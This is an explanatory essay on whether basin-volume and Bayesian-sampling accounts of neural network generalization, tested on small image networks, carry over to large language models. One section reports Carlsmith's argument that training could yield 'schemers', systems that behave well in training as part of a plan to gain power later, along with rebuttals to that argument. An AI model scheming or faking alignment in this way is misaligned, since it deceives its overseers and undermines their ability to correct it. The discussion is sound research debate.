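# Do basin-volume results from small image networks carry over to large language models?

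## The volume claim and the gap in scale

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on examples they were not trained on. Classical learning theory gives reason to expect them to generalize poorly, because modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, enough to memorize a set of images with random labels. Yet when the labels are correct, the same networks usually learn rules that also work on new images. The hypothesis attributes this mainly to the space of possible networks. It holds that, among all the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume, so a training method that picks among them roughly at random will usually pick a good one. Most direct tests use small networks and standard image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and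 CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Whether the results hold for language models with billions of parameters is an open question.

### Weights, functions and the prior

A network's parameters, most of them connection weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Once they are fixed, the network turns any input into an output, such as an image into a label or a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word. The loss is a number that measures how badly those outputs match the training data. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short step that way. A network that gets every training example right has zero training error and is said to interpolate the data.

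Different weights can produce the same behavior. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the input-output function it computes. This map is many-to-one, and some functions come from a large region of weight space while others come from a tiny one. The prior probability of a function *f*, written P(*f*), is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute *f*. The weights are usually drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution that supplies the starting weights for training.

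The posterior is the prior after the training data have had their say. In the simplest case a function either agrees with every label in the training set *S* or drops out, and

P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*) for each *f* that fits *S*, and 0 for every other *f*,

where P(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Guess and Check, the procedure of drawing random weights until a draw fits the data, returns functions at exactly these rates. Where no setting fits perfectly, a softer rule takes over: each setting θ counts in proportion to its prior density times exp(−L(θ)), with L the loss summed over the training data.

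Suppose that only two functions fit the data, one with prior probability 10⁻⁶ and the other with 10⁻⁹. Out of a billion random draws of the weights, about 1,000 will compute the first function and about one will compute the second. The sampler discards the rest because they don't fit the data. The first function therefore has a posterior probability of about 99.9 percent, and the second about 0.1 percent. Both fit the training data equally well, so the preference for the first comes entirely from how much of weight space each function occupies.

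A small change to the example reverses the outcome. Suppose the 10⁻⁶ function is the one that generalizes, and a million different bad functions also fit the data, each with probability 10⁻⁹. The bad functions then have a total probability of 10⁻³, so random sampling returns one of them 99.9 percent of the time, even though the good function is still the most probable single function. A million is a plausible number here. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives to a set of test images, and with two possible labels and 100 test images there are 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰. The volume hypothesis therefore requires good functions to have more total probability than bad ones, not just to be more probable individually.

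### Three claims that need separating

Discussions of "volume" often run together three claims:

- (a) Training finds each function about as often as posterior sampling does. Mingard and colleagues tested this for SGD and several of its variants, and reported close agreement in small networks.
- (b) A typical random solution, meaning a random setting of the weights that happens to fit the data, generalizes as well as a trained one. Guess and Check experiments bear on this directly.
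- (c) The chance of ending in a given basin, a connected low-loss region, is proportional to the basin's prior mass, whatever happens inside it.

If training returned each function as often as random sampling does, the two methods would have the same test accuracy, so (a) implies (b). The converse does not hold, because two methods can both score 90 percent on the test images while making quite different mistakes. Claim (c) does not determine how well the resulting functions generalize. A large basin can be full of functions that generalize badly, and an optimizer can reach basins in proportion to their volume while strongly preferring one part of each.

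The full volume hypothesis requires that good solutions dominate the volume, and that training find solutions in close enough proportion to their volume for that to matter. Counting random solutions addresses only the first requirement. The second is easy to overlook because much of the evidence comes from untrained networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies such networks and makes the second requirement explicit, stating that the prior at initialization should inform the bias of trained networks as long as SGD approximates Bayesian inference well enough.

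### The strong version and the basin version

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the strong version of the volume claim: "Neural net training samples from the Bayesian posterior." If so, the probability density of ending at any setting of the weights would depend only on its prior density and its loss. Training would be more likely to end in one group of low-loss solutions than in another of equal loss only if the first had more prior mass. The optimizer would reduce the loss, while simple functions would be common under the prior because of the architecture.

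Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks and offer it as a starting point. It holds in principle for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of a prescribed size to every training step, but only over unrealistically long runs. In ordinary SGD, the noise comes from the random choice of batches. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow the same kind of equation as a posterior sampler if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice the noise is stronger where the loss surface is steeper, so the distribution of trained weights inside a single valley departs from the posterior.

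Their basin version drops the claim about probabilities within a valley and keeps only the comparison between valleys. On this version, the total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the total prior mass of the basin around it. This is claim (c), but by "basin" Scherlis and Belrose mean the entire region of weight space that flows toward a low-loss area under training, which can be much larger than the low-loss area itself. Taken literally, the claim is then close to true by definition. If every run starts from a draw from the prior and then flows downhill with little noise, the chance of reaching a low-loss area is the prior mass of the starting points that lead there. The claim becomes empirical when the low-loss area's own volume is used as a proxy for the size of the region that flows into it, because the two need not be correlated.

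Scherlis and Belrose also endorse a weaker version that avoids this difficulty. Take two regions A and B of weight space, both with low training loss, where A might hold networks that generalize and B networks that do not. Let μ₀ be the prior mass of a region. Then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + log [density ratio],

where P is the chance that training ends in the region, and the density ratio compares how much probability training has piled up in A and in B per unit of prior mass. At the start of training the density term is zero. The strong version implies that for regions of equal loss it is still zero at the end. The weaker version asks only that the volume term stay the larger of the two. If A has 1,000 times the volume of B and the optimizer favors B by a factor of 100 per unit of volume, A still wins by 10 to 1. If the optimizer favors B by a factor of 10,000, B wins by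 10 to 1. Nothing in the equation says how either term grows with the size of the network, and the volumes get very small: Scherlis and Belrose put the chance of drawing one 31-million-parameter language model at random, to within a small tolerance in behavior, at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that researchers mean different things by volume. Their own definition says that, within the set of weights with zero training error, the part with low error on new data is large. They read Scherlis and Belrose as concerned with the volume of basins of low training error. The difference affects what counts as a test, because measuring the region around one trained network gives the size of that region but not the share of all fitting networks that generalize. Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume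 can be the basic explanation, since whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the new data used to test it, not on the training data alone. They prefer to treat large volumes of solutions that generalize as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions.

### The gap in scale

Random sampling takes a lot of computation, which is why the experiments are small. A network that guessed labels at random would fit 32 two-class images about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) draws. Structure in the images makes a fit more likely, but each added example can only make it rarer. Pakman and colleagues used a cleverer method from statistical physics to estimate the density of states, the amount of parameter space at each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used at most 600 training images, but their longest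 run still took 645 hours.

The experimental sizes in the table come from Pakman and colleagues, and the training procedure from Mingard and colleagues. The entries for language models describe common practice approximately, because individual models differ.

| | Small image experiment | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 76,000 to 152,000 | Billions, up to a trillion or so |
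| Training examples | 30 to 600 images | Trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Passes over the data | Repeated until every example is right | About one for most of the data |
| Optimizer | SGD or a variant such as Adam; none for random sampling | Usually Adam or a close relative |
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights for pretraining, the pretrained weights for fine-tuning |
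| Final training error | Zero | Loss well above zero |

The number of parameters is the most obvious difference but perhaps not the most difficult, because researchers can repeat an experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. It is harder to extrapolate when the terms change meaning. "The set of weights that fit the training data" is well defined when a network can label 600 images perfectly. A language model predicts text, and the same opening can continue in many ways, so even an excellent model has a substantial loss, and researchers must choose a tolerance to define the set. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem for the prior. It starts from weights already shaped by extensive training, and a prior over random starting weights may not describe the region around them. The optimizer row shows a smaller difference, because some small experiments also use Adam.

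Pakman and colleagues say they aim to isolate geometric effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not to model modern large-scale training.

### Why the answer matters for safety

People on both sides of a dispute in AI safety rely on some version of this picture. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether training could produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many long-term goals would give a system reason to behave well in training, while a system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and SGD should, other things equal, select a schemer. Because SGD might favor one class of systems regardless of the numbers, Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which says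 that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument. For a network that has learned four-digit addition from 992 problems, the functions that fit those problems and fail on new ones vastly outnumber the functions that succeed on both, yet trained networks generalize. They conclude that SGD does not sample functions anything like uniformly.

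Some commenters replying to Belrose and Pope accept that conclusion but count weight settings instead of functions. They argue that simpler functions have more weight settings behind them, so a count over weights predicts generalization and can still favor misaligned goals. Another commenter doubted that counting is the right way to reason about networks, and cited a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge, where a coin always sat, instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes stopped the agent from learning this shortcut. The argument resumed in May 2026 with the post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), which stresses that the result depends on the space one counts over. Similarly, the chance that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4,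 depending on which of three reasonable methods is used to draw the chord. One commenter proposed counting over all possible weight settings of an immense transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and expected friendly systems to be a vanishingly small share of the superintelligent ones. The post's author thought this was a more reasonable prior, but replied that it supports no strong conclusion until someone specifies the process that selects among those settings.

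## How often training and random sampling find the same function

Claim (a) is that training finds each function about as often as posterior sampling does. To test it, researchers need to estimate how often training produces a given function and how much posterior probability that function has. They can estimate both by counting, but only if some functions are common enough to turn up repeatedly.

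### A network small enough to count

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a very small network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units, and outputs a single 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists. The team drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each list appeared.

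If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some came up over and over. The frequencies closely followed the formula

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸),

where r is a function's rank, with 1 for the most common. By this formula the most common function takes a little over 1 percent of all draws and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. That is how Valle Pérez and colleagues arrived at their estimate that the prior spans 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can directly show only about ten of them, and the rest is extrapolation.

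The common functions were also simple. As a measure of simplicity, the team used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many distinct chunks a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the list of bits. A list of all zeros needs very few and a random-looking list needs many. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the list, which no algorithm can compute in general. The theory predicts

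P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. This is only an upper bound. It rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a simple function can still be rare. Nor does it prove that a network has any bias at all. It implies that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones will be simple. That real networks are strongly biased is an experimental finding.

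Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 118 of the 128 inputs and compared how often training found each function with that function's approximate posterior probability. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training data, so they used Adam and a modified SGD that returns more often to the examples the network has been getting wrong. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but only for a suitable choice of prior. The match was good when the prior gave the weights a standard deviation of 10 (before scaling for layer size) and much worse when it was 1. In their image experiments, the weights after SGD training had about a tenth of the variance assumed in the prior, which they mention as a possible sign that SGD is biased towards better solutions than volume alone would predict.

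### The same count on images and movie reviews

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard and colleagues, extended the comparison to ordinary datasets. It defined a function as a network's labels on a fixed test set, usually of 100 images. For MNIST, the label was whether the digit is even or odd. Two networks that agree on the test set count as the same function, even if they disagree on other images.

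To measure how often training finds each function, they trained a network from fresh random weights on 10,000 images until it first labeled all of them correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They repeated this between ten thousand and ten million times, depending on the experiment. A function's training frequency is the share of runs that produced its exact test labels.

They could not get the posterior in the same way, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. They used a Gaussian process instead. Each output of a very wide network with random weights is a sum of many small contributions, so it follows a bell curve, and the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. The only thing to work out is a matrix K that gives, for each pair of inputs, how strongly the two outputs vary together. It follows from the architecture, with no need to draw any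 weights. Conditioning on the training labels *y* then gives a new bell curve for the test outputs, with mean

K(test, train) × [K(train, train) + σ²I]⁻¹ × *y*,

where σ² is a small allowance for error and I is the identity matrix. A similar formula gives the spread. The team drew samples from this distribution, turned positive outputs into one label and the rest into the other, and counted. This works exactly for squared-error loss. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation that gets relative probabilities roughly right but tends to underestimate the absolute ones.

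Training and random sampling agreed very closely for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. A million training runs and a million posterior samples had 913 functions in common. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities usually matched to within a factor of ten, which is small given that an average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

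The team also tested convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a fully connected network on radar data about the ionosphere. They tried several variants of SGD as well, namely Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. The only text task was classifying IMDb movie reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one word at a time. The table gives results for squared-error loss, which needs no extra approximation.

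| Data | Share of posterior on functions found by both methods | Share of training runs on those functions | Average test error, posterior / training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.61% / 1.88% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomized | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.80% / 13.4% |
| Ionosphere | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% / 4.59% |
| IMDb reviews | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% / 5.22% |

Because the IMDb figures come from only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples, much of the missing overlap may be functions that one of the two sets happened not to include. A larger IMDb experiment with cross-entropy loss also showed a correlation, but only after the team multiplied the estimated posterior probabilities by about 115,000 to make them sum to one. The only evidence from text is therefore among the weakest, and it concerns sentiment classification rather than text prediction.

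### Where the agreement breaks down

In the table's row for randomized labels, training still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favors, but three quarters of the runs ended at functions that posterior sampling never produced, and the error more than doubled. Small training sets had a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, only about 40 percent of the Adagrad runs ended at functions that appeared in the posterior sample.

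Mingard and colleagues explain this by the strength of the bias toward large-volume functions. When one function has a far larger volume than the others, an optimizer with its own biases will still usually find it. Randomized labels flatten the posterior, so the optimizer's biases affect the result much more. In Scherlis and Belrose's equation, the experiment shrank the volume term, and the density term began to outweigh it.

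It is hard to say which of these cases a language model resembles. Text is less predictable than clean digit labels, which suggests the randomized case. But the image networks had to memorize every wrong label before training stopped, whereas a language model trained in a single pass never has to memorize the noise in its data. The large amount of training data also suggests closer agreement, since agreement improved as the training set grew.

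Even on clean data, the details of training mattered somewhat. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error on MNIST rose from 1.13 percent with batches of 32 images to 2.67 percent with batches of 512. The posterior is the same in both cases, so volume can't explain the difference. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as second-order, meaning that they matter to anyone tuning a network but are small compared with the gap between a network that generalizes and one that performs at chance.

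### What the design takes for granted

The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so it only approximates real, finite ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation by drawing random weights for a network with 784 units per layer and counting how often it produced each labeling of ten MNIST images. The frequencies matched the Gaussian process very well. Mingard and colleagues ran a better check that avoids the approximation. They returned to the seven-input network, drew ten billion random sets of weights, and kept those that fit 32 of the 128 inputs. SGD found functions at rates of a similar order to those in this direct sample, although with cross-entropy loss it found the most likely functions at about twice their posterior probability. So the agreement doesn't depend on infinite width, at least in a network this small.

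The coarse definition of a function worries me less than it might if the test images were all equally hard, but they are not.

Mingard and colleagues found that a few images cause most of the errors, and that mistakes on different images are roughly independent. A function's probability is therefore close to a product of one factor per image. Training and posterior sampling agree on 913 functions largely because they misclassify the same images at similar rates. This similarity is real, but it is much weaker evidence than 913 separate confirmations would be.

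The method also works only for common functions. More than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and no feasible number of runs would show how often SGD finds any particular one of them. The team could estimate the posterior probability of such functions, which falls roughly exponentially as errors increase, but they "can only conjecture" that SGD follows the same curve for functions this rare. They also reduced every dataset to two labels and removed the most common words from the IMDb reviews so that some functions would be probable enough to recur.

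### Why nobody can repeat the count for a language model

For a large language model, we can't measure how often either training or random sampling finds a given function. A trained model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and no two runs from different random initial weights will give exactly the same numbers. Exact matches become possible if we record only the most likely token at each position, but they are still very rare. Suppose that two training runs agree on the top token at 90 percent of positions, independently at each one. They agree on all of 100 positions with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Over 1,000 positions, perhaps two pages of text, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Mingard and colleagues had the same problem with images, where doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required. They needed at least thousands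 of runs per experiment, and the developer of a large language model can't afford to pretrain it thousands of times.

The posterior is no easier to estimate. The matrix K(train, train) has 100 million entries for 10,000 training images, which a computer can handle, but it would have 10²⁴ for a trillion training tokens, with one row for each prediction. The posterior would also depend on how much weight the researcher gives to small differences in loss, because a language model's loss never reaches zero.

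A coarser definition of "function" would help with the first problem. A researcher could choose 20 yes-or-no prompts, train many small language models from different random weights, and record each model's string of 20 answers. There are about a million possible strings, but if the models mostly agree, some strings would appear many times in a few hundred runs. This definition is legitimate because a string's prior probability is the sum of the prior probabilities of all the detailed functions that produce it. The prompts would have to be ones on which trained models differ, such as questions where a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

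With 300 runs, a researcher can't tell a string with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a billion, so they can't check agreement over many orders of magnitude, which was much of what made the image result impressive. Two methods could also match on 20 answers while differing in most other respects. Estimating the posterior frequency of each string would also require sampling low-loss weights without relying on ordinary training. Still, a large mismatch on even one well-chosen behavior would be evidence against claim (a) at that scale.

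### Whether the prior still favors simple functions

Even without a count, we can ask whether the prior has the strong preference for simple functions that made the small experiments work. A mild preference isn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The prior probability of each function has to fall about as fast, or complex functions will together have most of the probability.

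Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem, with tanh units, which squash their output to between −1 and 1. When its initial weights are large enough, such a network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the simplicity bias weakens. At a weight scale of 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so random networks were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones.

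Complex functions can have more total probability than simple ones even when each complex function is far less likely than any simple one. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each one's probability fell as 2^(−0.8K) instead of 2^(−K), their total probability would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions 100 bits more complex would then have about a million times more total probability.

The team trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points each. The chaotic networks fit the training data but did much worse on the remaining inputs when the target function was simple. SGD did not make up for the weaker prior, which is what claim (a) predicts. Multiplying the prior at each level of complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the data also predicted the main trends in what SGD found. However, the large weights both defined the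 prior and served as the starting point for training, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a bad prior from that of a bad starting point. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) say that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions with complexity. If the balance needs to be that close, it matters a great deal whether a different architecture shifts it.

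In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that architecture affects how complex a network's function tends to be when its weights are random. They drew random weights for many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the output varies across the input space. ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, gave simple functions at any depth or weight scale they tried. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, also strongly biased networks toward simple functions. Tanh and sine units gave more complex functions as depth and weight size increased, and so did layers that multiply signals together, as attention does in a transformer.

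A transformer contains components of both kinds, so Teney and colleagues measured one directly. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, random weights and prompted it with a single random token. It then generated 100 tokens, with the most likely token chosen at each step. Across 1,000 such networks, the sequences were on average relatively simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, which agrees with an earlier finding by Goldblum and colleagues. As in the smaller networks, replacing GPT-2's usual units with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, and using tanh or sine units made them more complex.

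This is the most direct evidence here that a transformer's prior favors simplicity, but it is limited. The complexity of one output is a poor guide to the complexity of the whole function, because a network that repeats one token forever produces a very simple sequence, whatever it would do with other prompts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the bias is strong enough to offset the number of complex functions, a condition the chaotic networks did not meet. Finally, a result for GPT-2 may not hold for newer language models. Many of them use gated layers, which multiply signals together, and Teney and colleagues found that gating raises complexity in small networks.

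A bias toward simple functions also helps only when the correct function is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic tasks, in which the correct label alternates as a sum increases. A ReLU network could fit the training examples perfectly, but it failed on new examples when the label alternated rapidly. Some networks with a bias toward more complex functions succeeded after the researchers tuned the strength of that bias.

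Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to reproduce the *Neural Redshift* pattern with a different measure. They estimated local volume, which here means the prior probability of the region around a random network in which the network's outputs stay nearly the same. If complex functions occupy less volume, deeper networks with larger weights should have smaller regions. The researchers did not find this when they tested five types of unit, one to five added layers and a tenfold range of weight scales, with 100 random networks for each setting.

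The result doesn't directly contradict Teney and colleagues, who measured the complexity of the functions themselves. One function can occupy many separate regions of weight space, so the region around one network may be small even when the function is common. The training results cast more doubt on using local volume as a substitute for counting. When the EleutherAI researchers trained their networks on modular addition, the ReLU networks had local volumes similar to those of networks with GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU, but more of the GELU networks generalized after first memorizing the training data.

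## Whether random solutions generalize as well as trained ones

Claim (b), that a typical random solution generalizes as well as a trained network, is easier to test than claim (a) because researchers don't have to find the same function twice. They only need to sample random solutions and compare the solutions' average accuracy on new images with that of trained networks. Four groups have done this, and their results conflict, partly because they used different amounts of data and partly because they did not all define "fits" the same way.

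### Searching without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks found without computing gradients still generalize. Their cleanest test was Guess and Check, in which they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, and their conference slides describe the task as two classes of MNIST digits with 16 training images. This task is small enough for a computer to collect thousands of random solutions. They concluded that with so little data the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy "comparable to SGD".

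Guess and Check is impractical on larger problems, so the team used Pattern Search and Random Greedy instead. Both methods try changes to the weights and keep the ones that lower the loss. The slides compare both with SGD on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 to 1,000 training images. They also compare Pattern Search with SGD on tasks with five labeled examples per class.

These larger experiments provide evidence about whether generalization needs gradients, but little about volume. A method that keeps every improvement still moves downhill from a random start, and it may favor some solutions for reasons unrelated to their volume. In slides for another talk, Chiang and colleagues concede that the larger runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. The direct evidence therefore came from tasks with very few images.

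### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the 16-image experiment with the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with Guess and Check. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, the two methods again nearly tied, with average test accuracies of 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for Guess and Check. They then switched to Kaiming initialization, the usual choice in practice, which scales the random weights in each layer to suit the layer's size. SGD's average accuracy rose to 96.3 percent, while Guess and Check's stayed about the same.

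The larger starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They make the network's outputs very large, so once the network labels every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. Training then effectively stops while the boundary between the two digits is still close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary further from the images.

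This is strong evidence against a pure volume account, because the change of scale didn't affect the relevant volumes. In a ReLU network like theirs, multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number scales the outputs but doesn't change the predicted labels. Narrowing the range of the random weights therefore doesn't change the prior probability of any labeling of the test images. It changed only how training went, which made a difference of almost 13 points in accuracy.

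Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary initialization. If solutions this accurate had filled most of the solution space, Guess and Check would usually have found one.

Guess and Check counts every network that gets the labels right, however narrowly. A defender of the volume hypothesis could object that the softer posterior, which counts each parameter setting in proportion to exp(−L), gives more weight to networks that get the labels right by a wide margin, and that those may generalize better. Comparing random and trained networks with the same loss would test this objection, but Peleg and Hein found that nearly impossible because the losses of the two groups hardly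 overlapped. They did overlap when SGD stopped after a single pass through the training data, and even then SGD was more accurate than Guess and Check at the same loss. Lower loss therefore does not fully explain SGD's advantage, at least at this small scale.

### Width, depth and the choice of yardstick

Equal-loss comparisons have another problem. Once a ReLU network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights drives the ordinary loss toward zero without changing a single label. Researchers therefore have to remove the effect of scale before they compare losses. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs for an image x. Chiang and colleagues used

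g(x) / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖),

where ‖W_l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer *l*. Peleg and Hein preferred

g(x) / (steepest slope of g at any training or test image),

which approximates how far an image would have to change before the network changed its label.

The product of the weight sizes is only a loose upper limit on the slope, and how loose can depend on layer width, so the same normalized loss can mean different things in narrow and wide networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random solutions within a fixed range of loss improve as the network gets wider, and they inferred that width enlarges the volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein, using their own measure, found instead that accuracy within a fixed range falls with width.

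Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which needs no normalization. They tested LeNet, a small ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) and a fully connected network on up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. Widening the networks made SGD's solutions more accurate, but the accuracy of random solutions and the chance that a random draw fits the data stayed about the same. Extra depth made random solutions less accurate, while SGD's solutions got worse or stayed level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions.

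On this evidence, width helps because of SGD, while depth hurts because of the architecture. Peleg and Hein do not think that depth is harmful in general. It is known to help when data are plentiful, and they speculate that it would help random solutions too. The width result is more troubling for claim (b), because it suggests that the gap between random and trained networks grows with width. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that the volume hypothesis fails in a simplified model when width is large compared with depth.

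### Density estimates from physics

Physicists have found random solutions that generalize better than trained ones by estimating the density of states, rather than drawing random networks until one fits the data. Zhang (2022) did this in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* for a toy problem in which a network sees 40 noisy dots from two interlocking spirals and learns which spiral each dot belongs to. The networks in the main comparison had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, so the largest had 258 parameters. Zhang confined every parameter to a fixed range and calculated the average test accuracy of all the settings at a given training loss. This average was between 83 and 87 percent, compared with 71 to 78 percent for networks that Adam had trained to the same loss.

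The trained networks may not have reached their best accuracy. When Zhang extended training from 2,000 to 5,000 passes through the data, their accuracy rose by two to four points, while the accuracy of random solutions at the new, lower loss rose by only one or two. The trained networks were still at least nine points behind the random solutions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks using molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating how atoms move. It treats the weights as particles and the slope of the loss as a force on them, which explores the possible weights more efficiently than random trial moves. Entropy here is the logarithm of volume. According to the journal version (2026), high-entropy states generally outperform networks trained by conventional methods such as SGD, and the advantage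 is greater in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared when the layers were 1,000 units wide. Another task concerned language, but the network studied only converted the output of a frozen, already trained text encoder into a number, so the result is not evidence about the parameter space of a language model.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because Peleg and Hein used very few examples and Yang and colleagues used many. The absolute numbers don't fit this well, since Peleg and Hein used up to 32 images, while Yang and colleagues used 40 points for the spirals and 250 images for MNIST. The difference is clearer relative to network size. Yang and colleagues had 250 images for 362 weights, whereas a full-width LeNet has tens of thousands of weights. If the amount of data per weight is what matters, that would also explain why the advantage disappeared in a very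 wide network.

The two groups also used different definitions of a solution. Peleg and Hein accepted any network that got all the labels right. Zhang, and later Yang and colleagues, looked at weight settings with low training loss, and Zhang's limits on the weights kept networks from reaching low loss just by scaling them up. Their random solutions therefore had to fit the data with some margin, as the softer posterior favors. This difference could explain part of the conflict even if the amount of data had no effect.

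### How Wang-Landau sampling works

Pakman and colleagues aimed to fill the gap between these experiments, using 30, 300 and 600 training images spread evenly over ten classes. Every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, but for their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, that number has 22,866 digits. In *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), Mele, Menichetti and colleagues calculate that checking every setting of just 100 binary weights would take more than 10¹³ years at one per nanosecond. They had already applied the same method as Pakman and colleagues to the training error of binary networks.

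A walk that flipped weights blindly would spend almost all its time among the networks that make up most of the space, and those fit the training data poorly. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, steers the walk away from places it has already visited often. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of how many settings have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm then works as follows:

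1. Set g(A, Q) to 1 for every combination of accuracies, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise return to the old weights.
4. At the combination where the walk now stands, multiply g by f and add one to a count of visits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are spread nearly evenly, for example until the least visited combination has at least 80 percent of the average count. Then reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
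6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose that, among networks that fit the training data, a test accuracy of 75 percent is a million times as common as one of 80 percent. A random walk that ignored g would visit 75 percent a million times as often. Once g reflects that ratio, the walk always accepts a move from 75 to 80 percent but accepts a move back only one time in a million. This offsets the difference in how common the two values are, so the walk visits them about equally often. An even spread of visits is therefore a sign that g has roughly the right proportions.

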